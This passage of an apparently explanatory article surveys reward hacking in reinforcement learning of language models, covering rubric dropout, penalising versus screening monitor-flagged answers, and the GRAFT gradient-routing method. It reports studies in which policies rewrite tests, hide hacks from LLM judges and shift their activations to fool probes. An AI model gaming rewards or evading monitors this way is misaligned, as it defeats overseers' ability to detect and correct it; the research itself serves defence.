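| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the 8B model's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The decline continued partly because, before GRPO standardises the rewards, dropping criteria at random only rescales the average advantage, so an exploit that beats the average answer still does so. Dropout also changes the noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion.

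Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect further. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the requirement 50% of the time. Block dropping raised the reference score further at the same dropout rate.

Other systems change what the rubric contains. *CARE* (2026) argues for updating rubrics during training, because a rubric may have a loophole from the start or miss a bad habit that emerges later. *DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training research agents, updates its rubrics as the policy changes. DR Tulu keeps adding negative rules for exploits found during training, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training, and a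 developer could combine this with dropout.

A reward can also combine a rubric with a different type of check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes StitchCUDA, which combines rubric scores with the results of running the policy's code, so code that only looks good earns no net reward. Rubric scores and execution results are less likely to share errors than two language models reading the same text.

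### What to do with a flagged answer

Disagreement between evaluators can identify suspicious answers, and so can a monitor, which looks for signs of an exploit. The training program can then penalise each flagged answer, drop it from the update, or confine its effect to parameters that the developer later removes. GRAFT, described below, takes the last approach.

For example, a group of eight answers might contain one correct answer, four failures and three exploits. The monitor flags two of the exploits and misses the third. The correct answer and all three exploits would normally score 1, and the failures would score 0.

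| Treatment | Advantage of a flagged exploit | Advantage of the missed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| Penalise, by cutting the reward to 0 | −0.54 | +1.62 |
| Drop before comparing the answers | No update | +1.29 |
| GRAFT | +1.25, in removable parameters only | +1.25 |

Penalizing the answers a monitor flags gives the policy an incentive to evade the monitor. An exploit the monitor misses then scores much higher than the flagged ones, so GRPO directly rewards whatever hid it. Dropping flagged answers instead of penalizing them reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. If the monitor flags too many honest answers, dropping them also gives the exploits it misses more influence on the update.

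### How policies learn to evade monitors

In November 2026, Wong, Engels and Nanda compared penalties with dropping, which they call screening, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, with ten runs for each setting. In the main task, which was programming, the policy could pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. The two monitors were a language-model judge and a probe, a small network that reads the policy's internal activations.

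With an ordinary penalty based on either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Under the judge, 29% of hacks came with an explanation after the code and 21% with printed test results, compared with 5% for each without a monitor. Under the probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later, the policy's activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text.

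The evasion also worked on judges that the policy had never trained against. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training, Qwen3 235B, fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A new judge brought in by rotation may therefore already be vulnerable to what the policy learned from the old one.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. But even a monitor with only random errors may not make honesty pay. In the programming task, passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. With a monitor that was wrong 10% of the time, the average rewards were:

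- Hacking: $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$
- An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success: $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$

By the same calculation, hacking earns more reward on average whenever an honest attempt has less than a 20% chance of success. This fits their finding that, without a monitor, all the runs on the hard problems led to hacking, but only 60% did when the training set included easier problems.

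Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking but also encouraged evasion. In the most extreme setting, with a double penalty proportional to the probe's score, the policy degenerated in 40% of runs into giving only wrong answers to lower that score. With the probe, screening prevented the shift in activations, but the policy still found hacks that the probe missed. Screening had no benefit with the judge.

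Wong and colleagues then tested two combinations of methods, both with easier problems and a more sensitive monitor. One added a stronger judge, and the other, which used a probe, added screening. On a medical task where the policy had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, both reduced this behavior to about the level seen when training did not reward it. On a biography-writing task, the judge version cut the rate of invented facts by 86 points, but the probe version cut it by only 9. The experiments covered one small model and known loopholes, and no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

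### Confining exploits to removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, proposed GRAFT in October 2026. The monitor decides which parameters an answer can change, and leaves the answer's reward alone:

1. The developer adds two sets of new parameters to the model, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, and freezes the rest.
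2. The policy answers with both adapters switched on, and every answer keeps its ordinary reward.
3. An answer that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters. A flagged answer updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The developer also trains the model with only the retain adapter switched on, using similar tasks that the policy can't hack.
5. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter.

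Flagged and missed exploits earn the same reward, so hiding an exploit doesn't increase the policy's reward. If an easy exploit already earns full reward through the forget adapter, training also puts little pressure on the policy to find one that the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the model can rewrite its own test. The monitor detected only tests rewritten to pass automatically. It missed solutions that removed the rule against reusing numbers or substituted an easier problem. With a penalty, the policy stopped using the detectable hack but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers, so the monitor would have reported no hacking.

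With GRAFT, the policy used the detectable hack in up to 38% of answers during training. After the researchers removed the forget adapter, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the task that it could not hack, the policy solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When both adapters learned from every answer, removing the forget adapter still left hacks in about 22% of answers, so the drop to near zero depended on routing the flagged answers.

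GRAFT also worked in six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the reward gave extra credit for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor did not flag "indeed". Penalizing flagged answers taught the model to use "indeed" consistently, while GRAFT avoided this. But in these tasks, the researchers trained the retain adapter partly with a penalty for flagged answers, so the monitor partly affected the reward. A version for supervised training worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, which learned from stronger models' transcripts without learning the hacks in them.

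*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. GRAFT also depends on the monitor catching enough of the main exploit. If the monitor catches none of it, the retain adapter learns the exploit like any other rewarded behaviour. If the monitor flags good answers by mistake, some of what the policy learns from them is lost when the forget adapter is removed. The policy keeps hacking until the end of training, so GRAFT is a poor choice when those hacks can affect real systems.

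In the heat-pump pipeline, a developer could flag answers that cite pages known to be unreliable and train the retain adapter on questions with hand-checked sources. Removing the forget adapter might then also reduce citations of unreliable pages that nobody had flagged. This is untested because none of these experiments used a pipeline of several evaluators.
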